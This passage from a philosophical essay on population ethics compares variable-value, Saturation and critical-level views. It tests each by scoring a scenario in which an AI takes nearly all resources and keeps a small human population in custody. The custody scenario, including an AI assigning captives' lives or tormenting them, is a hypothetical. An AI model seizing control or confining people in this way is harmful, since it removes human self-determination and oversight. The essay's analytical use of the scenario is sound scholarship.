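The value of an outcome, V, is therefore its average welfare after adding k imaginary people whose lives are neither good nor bad. With k = 0, this is the average view. When k is far larger than any population under comparison, the denominator is nearly the same for every outcome, so the ranking approaches that of the total view. An extra life improves the outcome only if its welfare is higher than V. An empty future has no average, but when k is above 0 its value is 0 without any stipulation, because its total welfare is 0 and its denominator is k.

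### Custody on the curve

The rule for how an average moves when people join the population still applies, with the k imaginary people included among those already there. If B people count besides the kept ones, and the AI keeps n people who live as well as those in the flourishing future, the custody score is very nearly

n ÷ (B + n + k)

provided that the flourishing future is much larger than B + k. When k is as large as the flourishing future, the score is higher than this by a factor of about two, as in the 10¹⁷ row of the table, and in the limit it reaches the total view's 10⁻⁷.

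| k | Future people only | Present and future people | Everyone who ever lives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (average view) | 1 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| 10⁸ | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| 10¹³ | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

The value of k hardly matters when it is small compared with the kept population, but it matters more than any other factor when it is large. Someone who thinks that extra people still add a lot of value when there are already ten trillion has to value custody at about 0.001, regardless of who is counted.

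When everyone who ever lives is counted, custody scores at most 0.09 for any value of k. With k = 10¹⁰, the hundred billion people of the past already bring g most of the way to its limit. It stands at 0.91 if humanity dies out now, and the kept people raise it only to 0.92. Most of the value custody adds still comes from raising the average. Using the square root of the average, in the spirit of V2, raises the score only from 0.083 to 0.096. Ng's weights, again set so that half the value comes from the first ten billion people, give 0.091.

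This version is slightly more favourable than the average view to kept lives that fall below the past average. An extra life now adds value if it exceeds V, rather than the average of 1. Under extinction, V is 0.91 with k = 10¹⁰, so custody would still rank just below extinction if later lives were at 0.9. With k = 10¹¹, the threshold falls to 0.5.

### Counting century by century

Hurka's own procedure values the people alive at each time. Suppose that each century gets its own value, with k at one million. Custody has one million people in each century, so g is 0.5 and each century is worth 2 × 0.5 = 1. A million years of custody is 10,000 centuries, so it is worth 10,000.

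In the flourishing future every century has far more than a million people, so g is almost 1 and each century is worth almost 2. With a hundred billion people at a time for a hundred million years, the flourishing future is worth about two million and custody scores 0.005. If the flourishing future instead has ten billion people at a time for a billion years, the number of lives is the same, but custody scores 0.0005. If custody lasts as long as the flourishing future, it scores 0.5.

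The score depends mostly on how long the AI keeps people. Increasing their number from one million to ten million at a time would raise the score by a factor of 1.8, and even larger populations could raise it only a little more. Making custody last ten times as long always multiplies the score by ten. If an AI needed few of its resources to keep a million people for a million years, it might also need few to keep them for a billion. If it kept them that long, and the flourishing civilisation would have lasted only a hundred million years, custody would score 5.

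These results also depend on k being small. If a century needed ten billion people to reach half the value that numbers can add, a million kept people would score about 0.0001, even if custody lasted as long as the flourishing future. The species analogy gives some support to a small k, since conservationists stop worrying about most species long before they number ten billion.

### What a generous curve implies

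Except in the century-by-century version, custody scores high only if k is small and the count leaves out the dead. If k = 10⁸ and only future people count, custody scores 0.99, with the kept population having a value of 1.98 and the flourishing future a value of 2. If the AI then raised its captives' lifetime welfare from 2 to 2.02, custody would be about as good as a future with ten million times as many people, all of them free.

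Strangely, the same curve implies that the children born in the next year, about 130 million of them, would by themselves supply more than half of the value that population size can ever add to the future. Everyone born after that, even over millions of years, would share the rest. A year later the count would start again, and the next year's births would be just as important. A defender can avoid the restart by fixing the starting date permanently, but it is hard to see why any particular date would be the right one.

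The small k avoids one problem with averaging over future people only, which gives a score of 1 for keeping a single contented person. With k = 10⁸, one person scores only a hundred-millionth, and the AI would have to keep a hundred million people over the whole of custody to reach 0.5. This is an improvement, but it depends on a value of k that nobody has derived. One way to set k is to ask what the curve implies about adding a single person.

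### Calibrating the curve

In *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, Spears and Stefánsson (2021) use a method from the economist Matthew Rabin, who showed in 2000 what refusing small gambles implies about large ones. Suppose someone maximises expected utility and, at every level of wealth, turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105. That person must also turn down an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any amount, because their utility curve bends so fast that it is soon almost flat. The same reasoning applies to a curve of value against population size, whose slope at one point, together with its concavity, limits its shape everywhere else.

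Spears and Stefánsson make two assumptions. The first, Weak Mere Addition, is that adding someone with an excellent life by the standards of today's developed countries does not make a realistic population worse. Their example of such a person is a typical professor in a rich country, whom they place at the 97.5th percentile of lifetime welfare in the world today. The second is that humanity's future will be so long and good that the average person who ever lives is better off than this professor.

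Adding the professor then raises N by one, which raises g, but it also lowers the average. For the outcome not to get worse, g must still be rising fast enough at the full size of humanity, past and future, to make up for the lower average. This means g can't have been nearly flat at ten billion.

The first example uses g(N) = N^α, with α between 0 and 1. If two trillion people ever live and the average life is three times as good as the professor's, α must be at least 0.67. If the average life is five times as good, α must be at least 0.80. With α = 0.67, about 32 million people at welfare 0.1 are better than 1,000 people at welfare 100. With α = 0.80, 5.6 million are enough. If only future people count, custody scores about 2 × 10⁻⁵ with α = 0.67 and 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ with α = 0.80. But N^α grows without limit, so it still leads to the full Repugnant Conclusion, and someone who adopted a variable-value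 view to avoid that conclusion would not choose this function.

The second example, rank-discounted utilitarianism, does have a ceiling. The economists Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber defend this theory, which ranks people from worst off to best off and multiplies each person's welfare by a weight that shrinks by a constant factor β at each step. Adding the professor moves everyone who is better off than the professor one step further along the ranking, which reduces their weights. Even counting only people alive today, that is about 182 million people. If they are all at most 1.0001 times as well off as the professor, β must exceed 0.99999995 for the addition not to make things worse. If they are about six times as well off, β must reach 0.999999999. With either value of β, just over a million people at welfare 0.01 are better than 100 people at welfare 100.

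Custody does very well on this theory, but for a bad reason. Suppose that everyone in the past had a welfare of 1 and that β is 0.999999999. The kept people, at welfare 2, and the people of the flourishing future both come after a hundred billion others in the line. Custody scores 0.99995, but the weights are so small by that point that even the flourishing future adds less than one part in 10⁴³ to the value of human history.

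Spears and Stefánsson's general argument covers every view that multiplies average welfare by a rising concave function of N. It starts from ten billion people, as Parfit's own statement of the Repugnant Conclusion does, so it meets the objection that both examples involve tiny populations, where these views are supposed to behave like the total view.

Let 1 be the lowest welfare at which one is confident that an extra life would not make things worse, and let γ be the average welfare of the ten trillion people who will ever live. If adding one person at welfare 1 is not a loss, g must have a certain minimum slope at ten trillion. Because g is concave, it is at least that steep between ten billion and ten trillion, so g must be much lower at ten billion than at ten trillion. The conclusion drawn from this is that ten trillion lives at any positive level are better than ten billion lives γ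 times as good, whether γ is 2, 10 or 100. The inequality proves a slightly weaker result, which is almost as troubling. For γ = 100, it guarantees the ranking only up to lives about 91 times as good.

If g(N) = N ÷ (N + k), an extra life improves an outcome only if its welfare exceeds V, so adding someone at welfare 1 is harmless only if k is at least (γ − 1) × N. For ten trillion people and γ = 10, k must be at least 9 × 10¹³. The ceiling still blocks the strict Repugnant Conclusion, but only barely, because with k that large, a large enough population at welfare 0.012 would be better than ten billion people at welfare 100.

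In the reference case, the condition removes nearly all of custody's advantage over its score on the total view. The table shows the lowest welfare at which an extra life would improve the flourishing future, where nearly everyone has a welfare of 2.

| k | An extra life must have welfare above | Custody score, future people only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁸ | 1.999999998 | 0.99 |
| 10¹⁰ | 1.9999998 | 0.50 |
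| 10¹³ | 1.9998 | 0.001 |
| 10¹⁶ | 1.82 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10¹⁷ | 1.00 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

If adding a life as good as the past average must not make the flourishing future worse, k has to be at least 10¹⁷, and custody then scores only twice what it does on the total view. If we require only that adding a life at 1.82 does no harm, custody scores a millionth. Custody scores 0.5 only if adding a life less than a millionth below the flourishing future's average makes the world worse.

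Hurka's V2 eases the constraint slightly because it gives average welfare diminishing returns, so a small fall in the average lowers value less. If f(a) = a ÷ (a + 1), k can be as low as 2 × 10¹⁶. Custody then scores about seven ten-millionths instead of two ten-millionths when the count includes everyone who ever lives.

Spears and Stefánsson conclude that these views either reject the professor or approve trades that should repel anyone who is repelled by the Repugnant Conclusion. A calibrated variable-value view will usually agree with the total view on policies that affect relatively few people. Spears and Stefánsson suggest that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion should perhaps not be a central aim of population ethics.

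### How a defender could reply

A defender could reply that humanity's future will be neither long nor wonderful. If people end up in custody, only 1.1 × 10¹¹ humans ever live, their average welfare is 1.09, and k = 10¹⁰ is enough to make an extra life at 1 harmless. But Weak Mere Addition covers every population that could realistically exist, so this reply works only if the flourishing future isn't realistic. In that case, there is little point in comparing custody with it.

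Another reply is to accept that the professor makes things worse. Sider reports that Hurka accepts the general claim that adding a person with a good but below-average life can lower the value of the world. The loss is also tiny, since adding one life at welfare 1 to the flourishing future lowers V by about 10⁻¹⁷. But it is hard to believe that adding such a life makes the world worse at all. It is also hard to believe that whether a child born this year improves the world depends on how well people live a hundred million years from now, which seems as irrelevant as how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

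The best reply is to evaluate the people alive at each time separately, as Hurka did. The calibration depends on assuming that the professor shares an average with trillions of better-off people who live much later. If each century has its own average, the professor is compared with other people of this century and is better off than nearly all of them. Adding the professor then raises both g and the average, whatever the value of k. A defender can keep k at one million people per century, give custody 0.5 when it lasts as long as the flourishing future, and still count adding the professor as an improvement. Adding someone could make a century worse only if that person would be badly off by the standards of their own time.

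This answers the calibration problem, but the older objections to counting the population at a particular time remain, and Grill thinks they are insurmountable. The procedure assumes that a life has a definite value at each moment and that these values add up to the value of the whole life, and he doubts both. Like averaging over moments, it also seems to imply that the deaths of below-average people can count as improvements. Hurka noticed this but, as Grill reads him, saw no way to avoid it. Grill considers spreading the value of each whole life evenly over its years and weighting each year by the size of the population at the time, but finds this arbitrary. Many people think, for instance, that events after someone's death can affect how good their life was.

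Assigning each life to the century of its birth would stop deaths from raising the average, but an AI could still raise the total value by changing when people are born. This was the decisive objection to adding up generation averages. In the earlier example, two people at 31 and 21 are born in one period and a third at 11 in the next. Suppose each of them stands for a million people and k is one million. The two periods then total about 22.8. If the million people at 21 are instead born in the later period, and everyone is one unit worse off, the total rises to 25. The problem disappears only if k is large compared with the number of people in each period, and then a small kept population is worth very little.

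Sider describes a theory, *geometrism*, that satisfies Mere Addition in full. It ranks people with good lives from best off to worst off. The first person's welfare counts fully, the second's is divided by a number r slightly above 1, the third's by r², and so on. An extra person with a good life always adds some value, but the weights have a finite sum, so the Repugnant Conclusion does not follow. Past people don't use up the largest weights, because anyone better off than they were ranks ahead of them. If everyone in the past had a welfare of 1, and r puts half of all the weight on the first ten billion people, custody scores 0.5 with all of human history counted.

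The drawback is that the theory gives more weight to welfare when it goes to people who already have more of it. With that value of r, taking one unit of welfare from the worst-off person in custody and giving 0.6 of a unit to the best-off person would be an improvement. Greaves calls this kind of result unacceptable, since even people who see no value in equality don't normally think that inequality is good in itself. Sider offers the theory only to refute the claim that every compromise between the total and average views must violate Mere Addition.

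In response to these difficulties, Grill suggests that extinction is bad mainly because humanity stops existing, and that no sum of individual welfare, weighted or not, will capture this. On this view, humanity's survival has value of its own, which custody could secure with very few people. The philosopher John Broome, whom Grill discusses, also allows that humanity's existence has value, but thinks that so many people have now lived that this value is already fully realised. If so, neither custody nor a flourishing future would add to it.

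## Views on which similar lives add less and less value

Unlike Hurka's and Ng's views, the Saturation View discounts a life only when many others closely resemble it. William MacAskill set it out in Forethought's draft *The Saturation View* (April 2026), which came out of his work with Christian Tarsney. In the draft's toy model, a small human population can reach two thirds of all possible value, but on the version MacAskill favours, a small human population kept by an AI scores about one ten-millionth, as it does on the total view.

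### The case for variety

MacAskill compares two worlds with the same vast number of people. In Variety, people lead very good lives, and hardly any two of them are alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. He finds Variety better, but most theories imply the opposite. Suppose we raise everyone in Variety to the welfare of the best-off person there. This benefits nearly everyone and harms nobody, so it is an improvement. The improved world has as many people at each welfare level as Homogeneity, so any theory that ranks worlds only by those numbers counts the two as equally good. Such a theory therefore ranks Homogeneity above the original Variety.

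Livermore (2024), in *Valuing Diversity*, defends a similar intuition by imagining space colonies of roughly a million people each, the same size as the population in custody. A society can found many colonies from one set of embryos, split into identical twins, or fewer colonies that each start from different people. Livermore sees a reason to prefer the varied colonies, even though he stipulates that total welfare is higher with the identical ones and that the colonists don't mind having near-copies elsewhere.

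In his follow-up to *The Saturation View*, MacAskill reports an objection from the philosopher Elliott Thornley that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people's lives worse and nobody's better. *The Reified Referent*, a forum post that develops this objection, describes two people in sealed rooms who will never meet. In one world, one gets a foot massage and the other a wonderful meal. In the other world, both get the meal, and all these experiences are equally good. The Saturation View ranks the first world higher, although neither person has any reason to care which world they are in.

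MacAskill replies that the claim is about the pattern of value in the world, and that anyone who values art or nature for its own sake has to reject Thornley's principle too. He also appeals to choices within a single life, since few people would choose to relive their best moment forever, even if they were guaranteed never to be bored. Paolo Lammens, commenting on MacAskill's forum post *The Saturation View* (2026), doubts that anyone can really imagine that guarantee. If we keep picturing the boredom, we count it twice, because the stated welfare levels already include it. This is a good reason to distrust the intuition, though it doesn't refute it. The sealed rooms are also less damaging than they look because, as the post acknowledges, nobody in them would feel an inequality between the rooms either, and many people think that inequality matters.

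### Types, intensity and illumination

The view starts from a space of *types*, which are qualitative kinds of experience or life. Joy and awe belong to different types, as do seeing and hearing. An experience's type does not include how good the experience is. Some types are closer together than others, and each region of the space has a size. MacAskill calls this space a landscape.

Each good experience adds *intensity* to its own point in the landscape, in proportion to its welfare, and a smaller amount to nearby points. Beyond a certain distance, its *reach*, it adds nothing. A saturation function φ then converts the total intensity at each point into *illumination*. Like g in Hurka's and Ng's formula, φ is concave and bounded, and it rises from 0 towards 1. Bad experiences have their own intensity and illumination, calculated separately. By default, the value of a world is

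V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) ds − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) ds

Here, s is a point in the landscape, I⁺(s) and I⁻(s) are the positive and negative intensity there, and C(s) is the most value the point can contribute. The integrals add up the contributions of all points. MacAskill assumes the total of C is finite, so there is a limit to how good or bad a world can be.

In the toy model, the landscape is a square of nine cells. The eight outer cells are types of life with substantial welfare, good or bad, and the central cell is the only type for lives with welfare between −0.01 and 0.01. An outer life spreads its welfare evenly over its own cell and every cell touching it, including diagonally. A central life affects only its own cell. The saturation function is φ(x) = x ÷ (x + 1).

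In MacAskill's example, two people of a corner type have welfare 3 and 5, so each of the four cells they reach gets an intensity of 2. A third person, of the neighbouring edge type, has welfare 6 and adds 1 to each of six cells, including those four. Four cells now have an intensity of 3 and an illumination of 0.75, and two have an intensity of 1 and an illumination of 0.5, so the total illumination is 4. A fourth person, of another corner type, has welfare −4 and gives four cells a negative illumination of 0.5 each, or 2 in total. The world's value is 4 − 2 = 2.

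This model avoids the Repugnant Conclusion because lives barely worth living can add value only to the central cell. However many there are, their total value stays below 1, while a varied population of excellent lives can approach 9.

### Custody in the toy model

MacAskill does not discuss custody in these terms, so the scores here are extrapolated from his formulas. Suppose that all human lives belong to one edge type and that a flourishing future would contain every type. If only future people count, the 10¹⁰ kept people bring six cells almost to full brightness. Their value is just under 6 and the flourishing future's is just under 9, so custody scores 0.67.

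But this depends on an extremely small scale, on which three people at welfare 2 would already have a value of 3, a third of the maximum. The score also excludes the dead. If the hundred billion people of the past belong to the same type, they already occupy the same six cells, and the kept people add almost nothing. Custody's score then falls to 2 × 10⁻¹¹, far below its score on the total view.

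### Custody on MacAskill's defaults

MacAskill says the toy model misrepresents the full view. He thinks a future close to the upper limit of value would need trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience, so a realistic grid would need at least that many cells, and each life or experience would have a tiny reach. If each life lit one cell out of 10²⁴, the kept people could light at most one hundred-trillionth of the grid, even if no two of them were alike.

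His other relevant default is *soft saturation*, under which value stays almost proportional to welfare until near-duplicates are very numerous. For illustration, he supposes that a type needs trillions of trillions of trillions of replicas to pass half its maximum value. Alternatively, the curve could stay nearly straight for longer. With φ(x) = x ÷ (1 + x¹⁰)^(1/10), value is still proportional to welfare to within about one part in ten thousand when it reaches half its maximum.

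If the halfway point is at 10³⁶ replicas, the 10¹⁷ lives of the flourishing future in the reference case could all be copies of one another and still have almost their full value. MacAskill prefers to count experiences instead of lives, but this makes no difference here. At one experience per waking second, a century of life contains about two billion experiences, so 10¹⁷ lives contain about 2 × 10²⁶, which is still billions of times below the halfway point. Custody therefore scores 10⁻⁷, as on the total view. Forethought's summary of *The Saturation View* describes the view as behaving like the total view at small scales with diverse experiences.

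### What would raise the score

Custody can score higher if near-duplicate lives lose their value sooner. To see how much higher, we treat human experience as a single region whose value is T ÷ (T + W), where T is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives there and W is the total welfare at which the region reaches half its maximum value. In the table, we count past people and assume that the kept people live much as people always have. In the right-hand column, the flourishing future spreads its lives evenly over a hundred regions of equal size, only one of which is human.

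| W | Flourishing future stays within human experience | Flourishing future fills a hundred regions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁹ | 0.17 | 0.00002 |
| 10¹¹ | 0.09 | 0.0005 |
| 10¹³ | 0.002 | 0.00002 |
| 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 10³⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |

Custody scores highest when W is small and human experience covers most of what a flourishing future would fill. Even then it can't score above about a sixth, because past people have already supplied most of the region's value. If the flourishing future fills many other regions, a very small W no longer helps, because the human region is nearly full before custody begins.

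MacAskill doesn't think human experience covers much of the range of possible experiences. In his follow-up, he writes that a future of joyful and highly diverse lives could still achieve only a small fraction of possible value if all of them were human-inspired, with no alien or AI lives. This limit would apply as much to a flourishing future that stayed human as to custody. It lowers custody's score compared with a future under human control only if people who kept control would go on to create very different kinds of minds.

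The kept people could also live in new ways. With W at 10⁹ and a flourishing future that fills a hundred regions, custody's score rises from 0.00002 to about 0.01 if the kept people occupy a region where nobody has lived before. If they spread evenly over ten such regions, it rises to about 0.07. If they did this and the flourishing future consisted only of near-copies in one new region, custody would score about 6.7, which makes it far better than the flourishing future, even though that future has ten million times as many good lives. Livermore observes, however, that a small population seems to limit diversity, although variety could build up over custody's ten thousand generations. With W at 10³⁶, variety would make no noticeable difference to the score.

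### Who draws the landscape

These results depend on how large the human region is and how quickly it fills up, and nobody knows how to measure either. MacAskill says that types, distances and sizes may just be mathematical devices for producing a plausible theory. He defends one assumption about the landscape in detail, *low-welfare confinement*, on which barely good lives or experiences can light up only a limited part of it. Lammens calls this an ad hoc patch, because barely good lives might come in more varieties than excellent ones.

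MacAskill replies that our considered judgements should determine which variety is worth having, and that the repugnance of the Repugnant Conclusion is itself evidence that the variety among barely good lives isn't worth much. He also replies that some experiences, such as creative insight, don't exist in a barely good form. He concedes that this second reply is weaker for whole lives, since a life of great joy and great misery can be barely worth living overall. If the view counts experiences, it implies that enough of these "rollercoaster" lives can be better than a population of excellent ones, a conclusion he doesn't find repugnant.

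A commenter on another copy of *The Saturation View* goes further, arguing that if there is no limit to how complex an experience can be, there may be endlessly many distinct ones. Rollercoaster lives could then keep adding value without repeating each other. MacAskill's formula rules this out because the total of C is finite, but this is another assumption he makes partly for the sake of its results.

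Few people have firm judgements about what share of all possible good experience is human, so although it may be reasonable to design a theory around one's firmest judgements, this theory gives little independent guidance about custody. Someone who already thinks custody is nearly as good as a flourishing future can draw a landscape that supports this view. Livermore suggests measuring how much one experience reveals about another and calculating a diversity score from the distances between them. This might show that two horses have more similar experiences than a horse and an octopus, but it falls far short of a landscape on which one could measure the human share.

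### Cheap suffering and distant duplicates

Additional suffering also counts for less and less, which MacAskill regards as the strongest argument against the view. Suppose that in the toy model people of one corner type already have a total welfare of −4,000. The negative illumination in their four cells adds up to about 3.996. Doubling their suffering lowers the world's value by only 0.002, while creating a single life at welfare 0.005 in the dark central cell raises it by almost 0.005, so doing both improves the world. Tobias Häberli, another commenter on MacAskill's forum post, objects that torture is no less bad for the victim because others have already suffered something similar. If an AI already ran enormous numbers of suffering minds, the view implies that tormenting its human captives in a similar way would make the world hardly any worse.

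Livermore avoids the problem by valuing the variety of good experiences while counting suffering in full, however common it is. MacAskill worries that value would then have an upper limit but no lower one, so a tiny risk of vast enough suffering could outweigh a near-certain utopia. He would rather set the lower limit so far down that added suffering counts for little only when there are astronomical numbers of near-copies. This makes the problem rarer, but the verdict is just as hard to accept in the cases that remain.

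Good lives can also lose their value because of similar lives far away. Häberli notes that distant aliens might have experiences like ours, and that we would probably never know. MacAskill replies that two populations affect each other's value only if some of their experiences are similar enough to overlap, which is unlikely for small populations if only very similar experiences count as overlapping. He adds that if our past already contained trillions of perfect replicas of an Egyptian society, it would seem natural to prefer creating something new. Häberli answers that the Repugnant Conclusion also involves enormous populations, so a theory meant to avoid it must also be tested on what it implies about enormous populations.

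The problem is worst in an infinite universe, which MacAskill thinks may well be ours. If every kind of experience already occurs infinitely often, each kind already contributes all the value it can. Extinction, custody and a flourishing future then have the same value, and the custody score is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. MacAskill leans towards using infinitesimals, which are numbers above zero but smaller than any ordinary fraction, so that extra lives could still make such a world slightly better.

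### Variety that people choose

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* agrees that varied lives are better than copies, but argues that MacAskill misunderstands why. Following John Stuart Mill, the essay holds that people discover what is worth valuing by living in different ways, which Mill called "experiments in living". It argues that nobody can map what is worth valuing in advance, because the people whose lives would reveal it have not yet lived. A theorist who draws such a map anyway, and adjusts it to fit his own intuitions, will get the results he wants.

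The complaint about the map is fair, and MacAskill largely concedes it. The essay is less convincing when it compares the view to historicism, Karl Popper's name for the belief that theory can reveal the course of history, because ranking possible futures doesn't require predicting which one will happen. But its point about discovery does apply to humans kept by an AI. An AI could assign each captive a different and pleasant life. Under the Saturation View, these lives would have the same value as equally varied lives that people had worked out for themselves. On the Cosmos Institute's account, the assigned lives would lack most of what makes variety worth having.

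## Critical-level and critical-range views

On the average view, on variable-value views and on the Saturation View, the value that an extra life adds depends on who else lives. On critical-level views, it depends only on how good that life is. These views keep the total view's sum but first subtract a fixed amount, c, from each person's lifetime welfare:

V = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (w_N − c)

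The amount c is the critical level. Adding a life above c makes an outcome better, adding one below c makes it worse, and adding one at exactly c leaves it equally good. If c is zero, this is the total view, so defenders of a separate critical-level view choose a positive c. In the reference case, custody then scores one ten-millionth, the same as on the total view. Custody does much better only if lives in the flourishing future barely exceed the critical level or fall below it.

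### Why subtract anything

Blackorby and Donaldson introduced this family of views in *Social criteria for evaluating population change* (1984). Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert later supported it in *Intertemporal Population Ethics* (1995) with an axiom called independence of the utilities of the dead. Roughly, if two outcomes share the same past, how well off the dead were should not affect which outcome is better. The average view violates this axiom, which is why it faces the objection about the ancient Egyptians. But the total view satisfies it, so the axiom doesn't show that c should be above zero.

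The usual reason for a positive c is to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. With c = 1, a life at welfare 0.01 contributes −0.99, so adding such lives makes the outcome worse. Mogensen describes another motive, which is to favour long, unified lives over short ones. On the total view, one life at welfare 10 is as good as two lives half as long at welfare 5. With c = 1, the long life contributes 9 and the two short ones contribute 8 in total. A positive c also gives a bad life more weight than a life that is good to the same degree. One person at 5 and another at −5 together contribute −2, so it would be better if neither existed.

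John Broome uses a different argument to reach a single critical level, which he calls the neutral level. *Should We Value Population?* (Broome 2005) starts from what he calls the intuition of neutrality, that adding a person to the world is in itself neither good nor bad. Most people apply this to a wide range of lives, from fairly poor to very good. Suppose that four people exist and that a fifth could live at either level 1 or level 2. If adding the fifth person at either level were exactly as good as adding nobody, the two additions would be equally good. But adding them at level 2 is better, since it is better for the fifth person and no worse for anyone else. So if "neutral" means "equally good", there can be at most one neutral level.

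Broome allows that this level might depend on how many other people exist and how well off they are, whereas critical-level views keep it fixed. He also doesn't claim to know where it lies. Frick (2017) explains in *On the survival of humanity* that Broome therefore can't say for certain whether human extinction would be bad, although Broome is inclined to think it would be.

### Custody with a critical level

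In the reference case, a convenient choice for c is 1, the average welfare of everyone who has lived so far. The past then contributes nothing overall, so extinction has a value of 0. Custody adds 10¹⁰ lives that each contribute 2 − 1 = 1, so it has a value of 10¹⁰. The flourishing future has a value of 10¹⁷, so custody scores 10¹⁰/10¹⁷ = 10⁻⁷.

This result doesn't depend on setting c at 1. Past lives contribute the same amount to all three outcomes, so they drop out of the score, which leaves

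custody score = [kept lives × (their welfare − c)] ÷ [flourishing lives × (their welfare − c)]

If both groups have the same welfare, the bracketed differences cancel and the score is the ratio of the two population sizes. Subtracting c reduces the value of each life by the same amount, so the billionth life still adds as much as the first, and value grows in proportion to population size, as on the total view.

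Giving extra weight to the badly off wouldn't change this either. Thornley (2022), in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, notes that one can add this weight by applying a curved function to welfare and the critical level before subtracting. As long as people are equally well off in custody and in the flourishing future, the resulting differences also cancel.

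If c is above 2, the ranking reverses. With c = 2.1, custody is worth 10⁹ less than extinction and the flourishing future is worth 10¹⁶ less, so extinction is best and the flourishing future is worst. Custody is better than the flourishing future only because it contains fewer people. The custody score doesn't apply, since it requires the flourishing future to be better than extinction.

### A small population with all the resources

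These results are consistent with the remark in Moorhouse and MacAskill's *No Easy Eutopia* that, on critical-level views, a small and well-off population might not miss out on most value. The remark concerns how to use "a fixed amount of resources". The same resources could support very many people at low welfare or fewer people at high welfare, and a critical level favours the smaller population.

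For example, suppose that a person's welfare rises by one unit each time their resources grow by a factor of about 2.7, starting from the amount at which life is neither good nor bad. On the total view, the best use of the resources gives everyone welfare 1. On the critical-level view with c = 1, this population adds no value, because every life in it is exactly at the critical level. The best population on that view has everyone at welfare 2. Each person then needs about 2.7 times as many resources, so the same resources support about 37% as many people.

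This supports the remark, since the total view's ideal future is no better than extinction. But the population that replaces it is only 2.7 times smaller, while custody has ten million times fewer people than the flourishing future. The AI also takes nearly all the resources for itself, so custody doesn't trade numbers of people for quality of life. Even if the AI gave the kept people everything the flourishing future would have used, each would have a welfare of about 18, and custody would still score less than two millionths.

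Later in the same essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill give a reason to expect this. They argue that if value grows in proportion to resources, a civilisation must control almost all the resources it could reach to achieve most of the possible value. They put the number of reachable galaxies at 20 billion, so an ideal society confined to the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value. On a critical-level view with a fixed c, value does grow in proportion to resources, since twice the resources can support twice as many lives at the same welfare.

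### When the critical level changes the ranking

Custody's score changes if lives are better in one outcome than in the other. The table keeps c at 1 and uses the population sizes from the reference case.

| Welfare in custody | Welfare in the large future | Custody's gain over extinction | Large future's gain over extinction | Custody score | Score on the total view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
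| 2 | 2 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 1.1 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 1.000001 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹¹ | 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 0.9 | 10¹⁰ | −10¹⁶ | undefined | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.9 | 2 | −10⁹ | 10¹⁷ | −10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

If lives in the large future are at 1.000001, each contributes only a millionth of a unit, and custody scores 0.1. Custody scores between 0.5 and 1 only if the large future's lives are between one and two ten-millionths of a unit above the critical level, and they are very unlikely to fall within such a narrow band. In practice, either custody is worth almost nothing compared with the large future, or the large future is worse than extinction and custody is the best of the three.

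Very small changes in welfare can therefore reverse the ranking. At 1.000001, the large future improves on extinction ten times as much as custody does, but at 0.999999 it is worse than extinction by the same amount. Thornley bases a general objection on such jumps. He imagines a long and turbulent life just above the critical level, and an otherwise identical life that falls just below it because of one extra hangnail. On a critical-level view, a single life without the hangnail is better than any number of lives with it, although a hangnail should hardly matter among so many highs and lows. A defender can point out that the total view has a similar jump at zero, but that jump is easier to accept because zero separates lives that are good for the people living them from lives that are not.

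The large future could fall below the critical level without anyone in it being unhappy. Mogensen takes an example from the economist Robin Hanson, who describes an economy run mainly by "ems", minds made by scanning human brains. Ems are easy to copy, and Hanson expects most of their work to fall to "spurs", copies that exist for minutes or hours to do a single task. Mogensen argues that a spur's lifetime welfare would be below any critical level high enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, because its life is so short. On a critical-level view, Hanson's future would then be a moral catastrophe. Moorhouse and MacAskill also note that a future of happy but very short-lived beings might have negative value.

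If c = 1 and a century-long life has a welfare of 2, spread evenly over its 876,600 hours, a copy that exists for one hour has a welfare of about 0.000002 and contributes almost −1. Dividing all the experience in the flourishing future into hour-long lives would leave its total welfare unchanged at 2 × 10¹⁷ but reduce its value from 10¹⁷ to about −9 × 10²². Custody, with its 10¹⁰ ordinary human lives, would be far better.

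But a spur may not have a life of its own. If it is a brief part of the life of the person it was copied from, there is no reason to subtract c again. Thornley (2025), in *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term*, gives an example in which someone can create either Tut\*, who will have a good life, or an entirely new person, Bukayo, whose life will be slightly better. On the total view, creating Bukayo is better, but on a critical-level view, creating Tut\* is better if this resumes the life of an earlier person, Tut. With c = 1, continuing an existing life for a further 2 units of welfare adds 2, while a new life at 2.1 adds only 1.1. If an AI stored people digitally and ran them intermittently, the value of custody could depend on whether each restart continued an old life or began a new one.

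### Where to set the level

Since custody's rank depends on whether lives are above or below c, a defender needs some way to choose c. Greaves describes a dilemma. If c is low, the view avoids the original Repugnant Conclusion but implies a similar one, that enough lives just above c are better than any population of excellent lives. With c = 1, for example, 10¹⁵ lives at 1.001 are better than ten billion lives at 100. If the average life so far has not been very good, this conclusion is not much better than the original.

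A higher c makes this trade easier to accept, because lives just above c are then good. But it also means that adding good lives makes the world worse in more cases. With c = 5, a future of 10¹⁷ people who all live twice as well as the average person so far would be much worse than extinction. A higher c also makes the Sadistic Conclusion worse, because adding even better lives can then rank below adding lives of torment.

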